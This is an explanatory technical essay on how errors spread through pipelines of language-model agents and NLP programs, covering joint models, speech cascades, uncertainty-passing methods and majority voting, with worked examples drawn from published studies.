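An agent can reduce an error most easily when it has another way to find the right answer. The models in *Hallucination Cascade* had already learned a lot about topics such as photosynthesis, and they corrected or weakened more than half of the claims the researchers tracked. By contrast, Singh and Pawar's agents were unlikely to have learned one company's costs for one year. Access to evidence makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it, since receiving agents with good evidence still copied wrong drafts.

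The connections between agents seem to amplify errors more than the individual agents do. In *Hallucination Cascade*, agents made only 7.3% of claims worse. But a modest error can still dominate the result if it reaches the last agent by several routes, enters through a source that all the agents share, or circulates in a discussion.

The main exception is a stage that turns information into a conclusion or an action. The analyst working from the wrong Boeing figure could amplify the error even with perfect arithmetic.

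Even moderate correction at each handoff could have a large effect in a long chain. If 90% of wrong figures survived each of the nine handoffs in the ten-stage pipeline, 39% would reach the final report. If 60% survived each handoff, only 1% would reach it. Real chains would probably correct fewer errors than this, because the errors that survive the first few handoffs are probably the most plausible ones, and later agents will catch a smaller share of them. Giving the analyst the original filing is therefore likely to help more than adding another agent that reads only the analyst's notes.

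## What did language-processing pipelines teach about joint models?

Long before language models could work as agents, researchers in language processing chained programs together and saw mistakes spread from one to the next. In a classic four-stage chain, a tagger labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and a parser used the labels to work out the sentence's grammar. A third program found entities, such as people, companies and places, and a fourth decided how the entities were related, for example that one company had bought another.

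Each stage usually passed on only the answer it rated most likely. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) call this a greedy pipeline in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, and cite an example of the accuracy lost. In semantic role labelling, a program works out who did what to whom. One such program had an F1 score of 91.2 when given correct parses, but 80.0 when given a parser's output. F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

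The obvious alternative was a joint model, which makes several linked decisions together, so evidence about the relation can also change the decision about the entity.

### When the second choice is right

Suppose a sentence mentions Disney and a film studio. The first stage decides whether "Disney" means a person or a company, and the second decides how Disney and the studio are related. The probabilities below are invented.

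| First stage | Probability | Then "founded" | Then "bought" | Then no relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Company | 40% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

A greedy pipeline chooses "person" and then "founded", without using the second row. That pair has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while "company, bought", which starts with the first stage's second choice, is the most probable pair at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If only the relation matters, we can add the two rows, which gives "bought" 48% and "founded" 32%.

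The same thing happens in systems that turn speech into text and then translate it. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, describe a speech recogniser that transcribed "has put the race on the top" as "has put the rays on the top", although "race" was among its lower-ranked candidates. When they translated the recogniser's five best transcripts of each recording, the top-ranked transcript gave the best translation only 45% of the time.

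### Keeping the alternatives

Roth and Yih (2004), in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, combined separate classifiers for entities and relations. Their method scores the possible labels, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to find the best combination that obeys a set of rules, such as a rule that only a person can be born in a place. The rules work in both directions, so strong evidence that someone was born in Paris can lead the system to label "Paris" as a place and not a person. Developers can also add subject-specific rules when the system makes its decisions.

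Finkel and colleagues kept the pipeline but ran it many times. At each stage, the program sampled an answer according to its probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, and passed it to the next stage. The most common final answer became the output. In the Disney example, 50 runs would give "bought" about 24 times, "founded" about 16 times and no relation about 10 times.

With 50 samples, this raised F1 for semantic role labelling by about 0.7 points on newspaper text like the parser's training data, and by about 1.2 points on less familiar text. Accuracy in judging whether one passage implies another rose from 59.1% to 60.9%. These gains are small compared with the 11 points that a related system lost to parsing errors.

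Passing on the 50 best parses worked about as well as sampling. Finkel and colleagues argue that such lists become less useful in long pipelines because each stage discards more of the earlier alternatives, so nearly all of the first stage's options could be gone by the end of a ten-stage pipeline. They tested only pipelines of two and three stages, so this advantage of sampling remains theoretical.

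Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, gave later stages the earlier stages' probabilities. An ordinary parser treats "this word is a noun" as true or false, while Bunescu's might use a value such as 0.7, both in training and in use. Parsing accuracy rose only from 88.5% to 88.7%, but the tagger was already right on 96% of words. The method helped more in a program that used a less accurate parser's output to find mentions of people, raising its score from 74.4 to 76.8.

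Considering every alternative parse would have been too slow for that second task, so the program received only the parser's top answer, with a probability attached to each part. All of the improvement came from using those probabilities to identify which parts were less reliable.

### When joint decisions fail

Joint models also had some early successes. Bunescu cites two from 2004, one in tagging words and finding noun phrases, and the other in splitting up and matching academic citations. But in 2005, Charles Sutton and Andrew McCallum reported a negative result when they combined parsing with semantic role labelling. Bunescu treats this as further evidence that joint approaches are difficult.

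A joint decision depends on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident second stage can override a correct first stage. Suppose the true figure for "bought" in the Disney example is 60%, not 90%. The pair "company, bought" then has a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.36, which makes "person, founded" the better pair.

### How many errors come from earlier ones?

*Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning* (Lê and Fokkens, 2017) measured error propagation within a single parser. The parser moves through a sentence, linking words by a series of actions that it never revises. Lê and Fokkens corrected its wrong actions one at a time, reran it after each correction, and counted any later mistakes that disappeared as propagated. By this measure, 1,399 of 5,177 wrong actions, or 27%, came from earlier ones.

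They then trained the parser further with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Like DAgger, this trains the program on situations that follow its own mistakes. The number of wrong actions fell by 14% to 16%, depending on the version, and the propagated share fell to between 22.8% and 25.5%. Propagated errors fell by a larger proportion than other errors, but most of them remained.

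When the first stage of a pipeline is a filter, it can matter much more than the later ones. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026) built a three-stage system in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*. The stages classify whether a post is offensive, whether it has a target, and what kind of target it is. If the first stage wrongly labels an offensive post harmless, the other two never process it.

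The system got all three decisions right for 71.7% of posts, and the first stage probably caused around 70% of the errors. Ren and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the errors to that stage, but this figure is probably a share of *all* posts. If it were a share of the errors, the first stage would have been wrong on only about 6% of posts, whereas its F1 of about 77 implies that it was wrong on roughly a fifth.

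### When simple pipelines won

By 2020, joint models had produced most of the best results for finding entities and relations. In *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction*, Zhong and Chen (2020) beat those models with a pipeline of two separately trained models. The first finds the entities. The second processes the sentence again for each pair of entities, with markers around each entity in the pair to show its type.

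This pipeline beat the best earlier models by 1.7 to 2.8 F1 points on three standard tests. Part of the gain came from giving its models neighbouring sentences as context. Without that context, the pipeline led by 1.4 points on two tests and trailed by 0.2 points on the third, where the best joint model did have the extra context.

Zhong and Chen's explanation is that identifying entities and identifying relations require different information. In their example sentence, "MORPA is a fully implemented parser for a text-to-speech system", the words "is a" are crucial for relating MORPA to "parser" but not to "text-to-speech system". When the two models shared one encoder, the part of a network that turns text into numbers, F1 fell from 88.8 to 87.7 for entities and from 64.8 to 64.4 for relations.

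Errors still propagated through the pipeline. In one test, the relation model scored 72.6 when given the correct entities and 64.2 when given the entities the first model had found. Despite these errors, the pipeline outperformed joint models because each of its models was better at its own task.

Zhong and Chen also tried training the relation model on entities predicted by a model, including its errors. This is close to DAgger's approach, but it lowered F1 by 0.9 points on one test and 1.6 on another, perhaps because the predicted entities added noise.

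Researchers used "joint" to describe two kinds of model. Some choose all their outputs together, as Roth and Yih's method does. Others share parameters during training but still find entities first and relations second. Zhong and Chen's pipeline outperformed models of both kinds, but their shared-encoder experiment is evidence only against sharing parameters.

Joint models have since done well on some tasks and badly on others. *Do the Benefits of Joint Models for Relation Extraction Extend to Document-level* (Saini, Nayak and Bhattacharya, 2023) compared five joint models with three pipelines. On single sentences, the best joint model had an F1 of 92.6 and the best pipeline 90.2. On whole documents, the best joint model had an F1 of 45.6, compared with 58.9 for the best pipeline.

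Longer texts give a joint model many more combinations to consider. The models also had fewer than 2,600 documents to learn from, compared with about 56,000 sentences, and the documents had four times as many types of relation. When Saini and colleagues used only single-sentence relations from the documents, the best pipeline still led 56.7 to 49.2. A shortage of training data therefore probably explains much of the gap. The two joint models that did best on documents were the most like pipelines, because they identify entities before classifying relations.

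Ren and colleagues compared their pipeline with a joint model that used one encoder for all three decisions. The pipeline scored 1.4, 7.1 and 0.7 F1 points higher on these decisions, but it had three times as many parameters and took 1.67 times as long to run. They trained each system only once for this comparison. In separate repeated runs, the standard deviation of the pipeline's score was 3.7 points on the second decision and 2.0 on the third, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

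### Speech with and without a transcript

Speech systems offer a clear test of the same question. A cascade transcribes speech and then uses the transcript for the task, while a direct model produces the final answer from the audio.

In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019) translated Spanish telephone calls into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In *From Sound to Sense*, Pang (2026) tested systems that find an object in a satellite or aerial image from a spoken description, such as "the vehicle at the bottom on the left".

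| Task | Conditions | Cascade | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU (Sperber and colleagues) | 139,000 training sentences | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| | 69,000 training sentences | 26.5 | 24.7 |
| | 35,000 training sentences | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| | 14,000 training sentences | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Finding objects, % correct (Pang) | Weak speech recogniser | 53.0 | 61.2 (basic), 72.0 (best) |
| | Strong speech recogniser | 80.8 | 61.2 (basic), 72.0 (best) |

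In speech translation, the direct model outscored the cascade only with the full training set. The direct model has to learn a harder task in a single step, and it needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. A cascade can also learn from recordings that have only transcripts and from translated text that has no audio. When Sperber and colleagues added 61 million pairs of translated subtitles, the cascade's score rose by 6.2% and the direct model's by 3.2%, although the direct model stayed ahead.

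Transcription errors were very costly. With perfect transcripts, the cascade's score would have been 58.2 instead of 32.5.

In Pang's study, the quality of the recogniser determined which design performed better. The weak recogniser often got words wrong that distinguish one vehicle from another, such as "bottom". The strong recogniser preserved these words, and its cascade scored almost as well as a system given the correct text, which found 81.0% of the objects. The strong recogniser's transcript left out very little that the task needed, so a direct model had almost nothing to gain by avoiding it.

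Pang's conditions suited the cascade because the speech was synthetic, the vocabulary was limited, and the recogniser had trained on the same kind of descriptions. The comparison also used only 500 queries. Even an accurate transcript would lose more in a task where tone of voice matters.

Sperber and colleagues also built a compromise, a network whose two stages they trained together. Its second stage receives a summary of the relevant audio instead of the transcript. The best version scored 36.7, ahead of the direct model's 35.3, but it passed on some of the recogniser's internal state as well as the audio summary. When the researchers added errors to the transcripts, its score fell by 17%, compared with 21% for the cascade and 9% for a less accurate version that passed on only the summary.

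### How a better stage can make the whole worse

If recognition errors do so much damage, improving the recogniser should help, and usually it does. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that replacing one model with a more accurate one can make a later model *less* accurate, even after the developer retrains the later model on the new outputs. They call this a self-defeating improvement and give several causes:

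- **The upgrade improves the wrong thing.** An image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike. A later model that identifies dog breeds gets worse.
- **The later model is too simple to benefit.** In one illustration, the first model places points on a plane and the second separates them with a straight line. The improved points are closer to the truth, but only a curve would separate them well.
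- **The later model has too little data.** It could use the better outputs in principle, but the new pattern is too complex to learn from the examples available.
- **Two earlier models become too similar.** A later model combines their outputs, and the upgraded one now makes the same predictions as the other, so it no longer adds any information.

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

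Something similar could happen in the report pipeline. Suppose the extracting agent gets 8% of figures wrong, mostly by leaving blanks or giving absurd values, and the analyst catches three-quarters of these errors. Then 2% of the figures in the report are wrong. A new extractor gets only 5% wrong, but its errors are plausible and the analyst catches only a fifth of them. Now 4% of the figures in the report are wrong, twice as many as before, even though the extractor does better on its own test. A developer who upgrades the model behind one agent should therefore test the whole chain again.

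### What carries over to agents?

An agent that reports one cost figure discards the alternatives, just as a greedy tagger does. Rules like Roth and Yih's could help recover those alternatives, and many suitable rules apply to financial reports. Suppose a company's revenue is definitely $100 million, but the extracting agent is unsure about costs and gross profit. It gives a 60% chance that costs were $71 million and a 40% chance that they were $63 million. It gives a 90% chance that gross profit was $37 million and a 10% chance that it was $29 million.

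Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, so only two combinations are possible. Costs of 71 and profit of 29 have a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while costs of 63 and profit of 37 have 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the agent's probabilities for the two figures are independent, there is about an 86% chance that the correct cost is 63, which the agent had rated less likely. An ordinary program can do this calculation, but the agent must supply alternatives with sensible probabilities.

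Developers can also borrow researchers' method of substituting correct answers, replacing one agent's output with a version that a person has checked and measuring how much the final result improves. A large gain, like the one Sperber and colleagues found with perfect transcripts, means the handoff is worth fixing. If the gain is small, even a perfect joint model could improve the result only slightly by removing errors from that stage.

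Other lessons transfer less well. A tagger chooses from a short list of labels and gives each a probability, but an agent writes free text, in which the same answer can take many forms, so combining probabilities is much harder. However, agents can let a later stage influence an earlier one, which Finkel and colleagues wanted but their pipeline couldn't do. For example, an analyst agent can ask the extractor to look at a figure again.

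The shortage of training data also matters less, because a general language model can attempt every stage without special training. A single agent doing the whole job usually still settles the figures before it interprets them, unlike a joint model. Its main advantage is that it can keep the source and its earlier reasoning in view, so it has a chance to go back and revise the figures.

### Training agents together

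Training agents together can also reduce errors between them, because each learns to produce what the next one needs. Within a single network, training can trace a mistake in the final answer back through every calculation. It can't trace the mistake back through text passed between agents, because a small change to a network doesn't produce a small change in a word.

Wu and colleagues also point out practical obstacles: an outside company may own some of the models, developers update models at different times, and one model may serve hundreds of others with different needs. All three apply to agents that run on a commercial language model.

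Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with words, because it needs only a score for the finished result. But a single score gives little information about which agent to correct. A failed report from the ten-stage pipeline contains about 1.2 new errors on average, so an equal penalty for every agent would penalize nearly nine out of ten that did their own part correctly.

More attempts at each task make the training signal clearer. In one of Lê and Fokkens' methods, training with one sampled attempt per sentence lowered the parser's accuracy from 89.4% to 88.9%, while training with eight raised it to 90.6%. Parsing a sentence eight times takes little compute, but eight runs of a ten-agent pipeline, with all its searches and tool calls, would take far more.

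The parser and the two-stage translation network are encouraging examples of training on the final result, but neither is a team of language-model agents. Agents trained together might also come to depend on quirks in one another's output, so that replacing one would mean retraining the rest. Most developers would probably do better to start by improving the agent whose output, when corrected, most improves the final result, and to score each change on the finished report.

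## Does passing uncertainty downstream help?

An agent that hands over a single cost figure usually gives no sign of whether it read the number from a clear table or guessed between two candidates. Developers can respond in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- They can estimate the chance that the chain has failed. A program follows the run and calculates how likely the final result is to be wrong, and the agents may never see this number.
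- They can have each agent pass on a confidence score, so that the analyst learns the extractor is 70% sure of its figure.
- They can have each agent pass on the alternatives, which means listing the other values it considered and a probability for each.

An estimate of failure improves a report only if someone acts on it. The analyst can use a score to judge whether to doubt the figure, and a list of alternatives to choose a replacement.

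Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that a score can also change its meaning as it moves between agents. A later agent might read a 70% score for one figure as a score for the whole analysis.

### What a score of 70% leaves out

Suppose the extractor is 70% sure that Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion. The analyst then finds a press release saying that costs fell from $65 billion the year before. Suppose such a statement appears 90% of the time when costs fell and 10% of the time when they rose. The analyst multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of seeing the statement if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

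| Cost | Handoff A: before | A: after | Handoff B: before | B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71.2 billion | 70% | 23% | 70% | 50% |
| $63.1 billion | 25% | 75% | 5% | 32% |
| $66.0 billion | 5% | 2% | 25% | 18% |

The score and the new evidence are the same in both cases, but the analyst should switch to $63.1 billion in A and keep $71.2 billion in B. An analyst that received only "$71.2 billion, 70% sure" could not tell the cases apart and would not have the $63.1 billion figure to switch to. The score would be enough if the analyst could reopen the filing, because it would only need to know that the figure was worth checking.

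### Does a guess turn into a fact?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that handoffs make guesses look like facts. In their example, one agent assigns probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% to three possible search queries, while another assigns 36%, 34% and 30%. Both send the same query. A later agent that sees only the query has to rate both choices as equally reliable, however carefully it examines the query. The format can also make a guess look more reliable than it is, because a complete tool call looks valid and a filled-in field looks checked.

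To test how much uncertainty a handoff passes on, they had a small model with 1.5 billion parameters answer questions by searching the web. They sampled 20 answers to each question and classed the model as uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. They then tested how well a second program could identify the uncertain cases from different kinds of handoff. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random uncertain case ranks above a random certain one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

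| What the second program received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.67 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.79 |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.87 |

Passing only the answer hid most of the model's uncertainty, and adding a score restored little of it. But the experiment measured whether the second program could detect uncertainty, not whether any answer improved. By a strict definition, the model was highly uncertain on about 79% of the questions, so a stronger model might have less uncertainty to lose in the handoff.

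*Lost in Communication* calls the loss "vanishing uncertainty" and tests for it more directly. One agent answers a question, an orchestrator relays the reply, and the researchers apply four standard measures of uncertainty to both outputs. Comparing the results shows whether uncertainty was missing from the first agent's answer or was lost in the relay. These measures cover only a model's confidence in its own output, so an orchestrator can be very confident that it has copied a reply correctly even when that reply was a guess.

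Relaying a claim can also make it sound less certain. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through chains of AI systems and found that texts with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence. A guess would then sound firmer and an established fact weaker. The term "confidence laundering" describes only the first change, but both make it harder for the analyst to know which figures to check.

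### Predicting that a chain has failed

Two early methods estimate uncertainty along a single agent's run. SAUP, which Qiwei Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines the uncertainty of all the steps, weighting each step according to how far the reasoning has drifted and how well it fits the agent's observations.

UProp, which Jinhao Duan and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates a decision's uncertainty into a part that comes from the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions. Suppose the extractor has a 70% chance of reporting that costs rose and a 30% chance of reporting that they fell, and the analyst always repeats the direction it receives. The analyst's conclusion then has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and all of it is inherited. If the conclusion could still vary after the extractor's report was fixed, that remaining uncertainty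 would come from the analyst. UProp estimates the two parts by sampling alternative decisions and runs, which takes time.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, extend the idea to teams of agents and update the estimate while the team works. Each output has a local risk *u*, based either on the agent's stated confidence or on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The agent also reports how much it relied on each incoming message, as a number α between 0 and 1. If the messages have risks *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the risk of the new output is

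*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × (1 − α₁*r*₁) × (1 − α₂*r*₂) × …

An agent's output is correct only if the agent makes no error of its own and adopts none from the messages it receives. In the ten-stage pipeline, with *u* = 0.05 and α = 1 at every stage, the formula reduces to the product rule and gives a final risk of 40%. With α = 0.8, the final risk is about 19%.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four painters each work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one worked. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divide by four and get 47.25, while a third gets 189. A fourth agent sides with the majority and puts its own risk at 10%. The formula puts it at 47%:

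1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.47

This is a much better warning, but the team's answer is still 47.25.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on maths, medical and programming questions, using AUROC to measure how well it rated wrong answers as riskier than right ones. The median gain for final answers was about 7%, though AUROC fell in a few cases. In a four-agent sequence answering medical questions, it rose from 0.754 to 0.842. They also report an average gain of 48% on a measure of how much accuracy improves when a developer discards the riskiest outputs first, but some of the starting scores were close to zero, including one that rose from 0.045 to 0.209, a gain of 361%.

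Most of the improvement came from adding up the risk of earlier messages. When Liu and colleagues set every α to 1, ignoring the agents' reports of how much they relied on each message, AUROC fell by only about 0.01 on average. On the same medical questions, UProp, which was designed for single agents, scored 0.650, lower than the 0.754 from the last agent's word probabilities alone. UProp took 11.3 seconds per question, compared with 1.3 seconds for PropUQ-MAS.

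### What if the receiver corrects the sender?

In the PropUQ-MAS formula, a riskier message can never make the next output safer. Ganguly and colleagues developed IE-Prop to allow for receivers that spot mistakes and receivers that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It uses each exchange to learn two effects on the receiver's risk, one for when the sender was right and one for when the sender was wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk.

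The effects are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an error, so that the program can add them. Suppose the receiver's own work suggests log-odds of −2, which is a 12% risk. The exchange contributes −0.5 if the sender was right and +2 if the sender was wrong. With a 30% chance that the sender was wrong, the total is

−2 + 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 2 = −1.75

which is a 15% risk. With a 70% chance, the risk would be 32%. If the receiver had clearly corrected the sender's mistake, the second effect could be negative.

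IE-Prop improved AUROC by about 0.05 on average over a program that read only the receiving agent's text. In sequences of agents, tracing risk back through several agents rather than only to the immediate sender accounted for about 0.02. The advantage over PropUQ-MAS is less certain. On question types IE-Prop had not trained on, seven of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and each method did better in one of the other two.

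IE-Prop needs past runs with labelled errors, and it can score an exchange only after the receiver has replied. It is therefore suited to choosing which finished reports a person should review. Its two effects also don't reliably explain how errors spread. In a hierarchical team, reversing the model's information about which senders were right improved its predictions. Extra training mostly fixed this but barely changed the accuracy of its ordinary predictions.

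### Which methods improve the final answer?

SAUP, UProp, PropUQ-MAS and IE-Prop estimate risk but don't change the answer. LProp, from the group that made the confidence-laundering argument, is the clearest example of an agent method that improves final answers by passing uncertainty downstream.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each task between a source, which gets the first part of the evidence, and a receiver, which gets only the later parts. The source passes on a list of possible answers, each with a probability and a set of numbers, typically 64, that summarise the model's internal state when it processed that answer. A small trained network revises the probabilities as new evidence arrives.

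In one statistics question, the source gave 92% to answer D and 5% to the correct answer, B. The probability of B rose to 77% after the receiver saw a separate derivation, and to 87% after a check of that derivation. If the source had passed on only "D, 92% sure", the receiver would have had little reason to consider B.

LProp gave better answers than four other methods in all eight combinations of model and test. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.3 points, a difference of one question, to 12 points. Three of the other methods only estimate risk, so the researchers added a step in which the agent saw the estimate and reconsidered its answer. LProp trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each test, which may explain part of its lead.

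A fairer comparison kept the questions and new evidence the same and changed what the source handed over. The table shows the number of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Questions | Source's first answer | Probabilities only | Short text summary | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no, from a passage) | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
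| MMLU mathematics | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

The new evidence probably accounts for much of the rise over the source's first answers, so the differences between the last three columns better measure the value of the handoff. Probabilities alone did worst on every test, while a text summary of at most 128 tokens came close to LProp. The summary covered the source's evidence rather than its uncertainty, so this supports giving later agents the evidence itself.

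A text summary is also more practical for most developers. LProp needs access to a model's internal state, which most commercial models don't give users, and developers have to refit it for each new model.

LProp can recover only answers that are on the list of candidates. On BoolQ, where the list always contains both "yes" and "no", it corrected 182 of 291 wrong answers but also changed 51 right answers to wrong ones. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four sampled answers, it corrected 21 of 267. If the extractor's list does not include $63.1 billion, passing the list on will not help the analyst find that figure.

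### Can the receiver trust the score?

A confidence score is calibrated if answers marked "70% sure" are right 70% of the time. Small calibration errors compound along a chain. If ten stages each have a confidence score of 98% but are right only 95% of the time, multiplying the scores gives an 82% chance of success, when the true chance is 60%.

Stated confidence can also be misleading. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a method that relied on Mistral-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.42 on BoolQ, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The tests of PropUQ-MAS, IE-Prop and LProp all used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and leading models may judge their own work better.

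Even a well-calibrated confidence score can become inaccurate as figures move down the chain. Suppose the extractor marks 100 figures as 70% sure, and 70 of them are right. The analyst then removes 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 80 that remain, 87.5% are right, but they are still labeled 70%. Each stage that filters or revises figures therefore needs to update their scores.

### When two opinions share a source

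Agents can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each becomes 70% sure that costs rose. If their evidence is independent, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about an 84% chance that costs rose. If both read the same press summary, the second opinion adds no evidence, so the figure should stay at 70%.

PropUQ-MAS can err in the opposite direction, because it treats each message as a separate chance of picking up an error. In the painters example, the two wrong agents made the same error. If their errors always overlapped as much as possible, the final risk would be about 35%, not 47%. Passing on the source of each claim would at least let the receiver see that two opinions have the same origin.

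### Long messages and inattentive receivers

Passing alternatives also makes messages longer. Twenty figures with three candidates each form about 3.5 billion combinations. Listing the candidates separately takes only 60 entries, but it doesn't show which values belong together.

Written explanations also use many tokens. One method in Shi and colleagues' comparison keeps the agent's confidence and reasons in memory and has the agent reconsider when it is unsure. With Qwen3-8B, it used about 4,700 tokens per BoolQ question, compared with about 580 for LProp, though these counts leave out LProp's training and the storage of its internal data. Agents could use fewer tokens by passing on alternatives only when they would change the conclusion. The analyst needs both $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion as possible costs because they imply opposite trends from $65 billion, but it doesn't need both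 $71.2 billion and $71.3 billion because they imply the same trend.

The receiver may still ignore the signal. In the handoff experiments described earlier, telling a model that a draft was unverified made no clear difference to how often it copied errors. *DebUnc*, by Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, tests two ways of conveying confidence between debating agents. One puts the confidence in the prompt, and the other adjusts the receiving model's attention, which controls how much each word influences its output. Adjusting attention doesn't depend on the receiver following an instruction, but it requires access to the model's internals and would give more influence to an agent that is confidently wrong.

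### When should an agent ask or stop?

A system can use risk estimates to withhold its riskiest answers, which can make the remaining answers more accurate. With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, LProp's accuracy was 83% on all questions, 92% without the riskiest 30%, and 95% without the riskiest half. The withheld questions still need to be answered another way.

In a chain, refusals compound just as errors do. If each of ten stages independently stopped on 5% of its inputs, about 40% of reports would never be finished. A stage could instead flag a doubtful figure and continue, if a later stage can resolve it.

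Asking a question is worthwhile when the interruption does less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. If a wrong figure does 20 times as much harm as an interruption, and the answer always settles the matter, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. An overconfident agent following this rule would ask too rarely.

The agent also needs to know why it is unsure. If the request doesn't specify which year's costs to use, the user can help. If the calculation is hard, the user probably can't, and a second attempt or a better tool is more useful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has an agent report uncertainty signals with each action, and includes tasks whose goals are labelled as underspecified.

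Xia and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that must say whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules on buying laptops. Its search finds the spending limits for employees but little about contractors. The assistant can search again and, if the evidence is still thin, warn the user. For this to work, the search stage has to report that the contractor rules are missing, because a general score of 70% would not identify what to look for.

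## When does running agents in parallel remove errors?

A low confidence score and disagreement between agents are both signs that an answer may be wrong, but disagreement doesn't depend on any agent judging its own work. A developer who doubts the extracting agent can run three copies of it on the same filing and keep whichever figure at least two report.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably when each of its parts sometimes fails. His basic component, the majority organ, takes three signals that should be identical and outputs the value that at least two of them carry.

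### A vote among three

Suppose three agents do the same stage independently, and each is right with probability *p*. All three are right with probability *p*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any of the three could be the wrong one. The majority is therefore right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

At *p* = 0.95, a majority vote among three independent agents is correct 99.3% of the time, so the error rate per stage falls from 5% to about 0.7%. With a vote at every stage, the ten-stage pipeline succeeds 93% of the time instead of 60%, for three times the work.

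Voting after each step works better than voting once at the end. Running the whole pipeline three times and comparing the finished reports costs about the same, but each run is right only 60% of the time, so at least two of the three are right only 65% of the time. A majority vote improves accuracy only if each agent is right more than half the time. If each of three agents is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

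Von Neumann also allowed for mistakes by the voter. If the voter fails with probability ε and each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

In a chain of agents, the voter may be another language model that reads the three answers and picks one. If this model errs 2% of the time, the ten-stage pipeline succeeds 76% of the time instead of 93%. If it errs 5% of the time, like the agents, each stage is right 94.3% of the time, which is worse than using one agent without a vote. A short program that compares three numbers avoids most of this problem.

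Triplicating everything was not enough for the machines of 1952. Von Neumann's more practical design used a bundle of wires to carry each signal. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing 0.5% of the time, would have needed about 14,000 copies of every wire to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more copies would have made it 1,600 times more reliable. The design also had to keep shuffling the wires, because wires that branch from the same source share its errors, and a vote among them can't correct those.

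### Faults that reach every copy

Copies of an agent can share a source of error. Three extractors might all read the same badly scanned table, or receive the same instruction with the wrong year in it. A vote can't remove these common-cause failures because the copies agree on the wrong answer.

Suppose one fifth of each agent's failures are common-cause, meaning they affect all three copies at once. Each agent's 5% error rate then consists of a 1% chance of a shared failure and a 4% chance of an independent one. The vote fails if the shared failure occurs (1%) or if at least two copies fail independently (about 0.5%). Each stage is then right 98.5% of the time, and ten-stage success falls from 93% to 86%.

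| Copies at each stage | All failures independent | One fifth common-cause | Half common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 93% | 86% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 78% |
| 9 | 99.97% | 90% | 78% |

If one fifth of errors have a cause shared by every copy, adding copies can't raise the chain's success rate much above 90%, because each of the ten steps still succeeds only 99% of the time, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904. A developer who has reached this limit would gain more from fixing the badly scanned table than from running more extractors.

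### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

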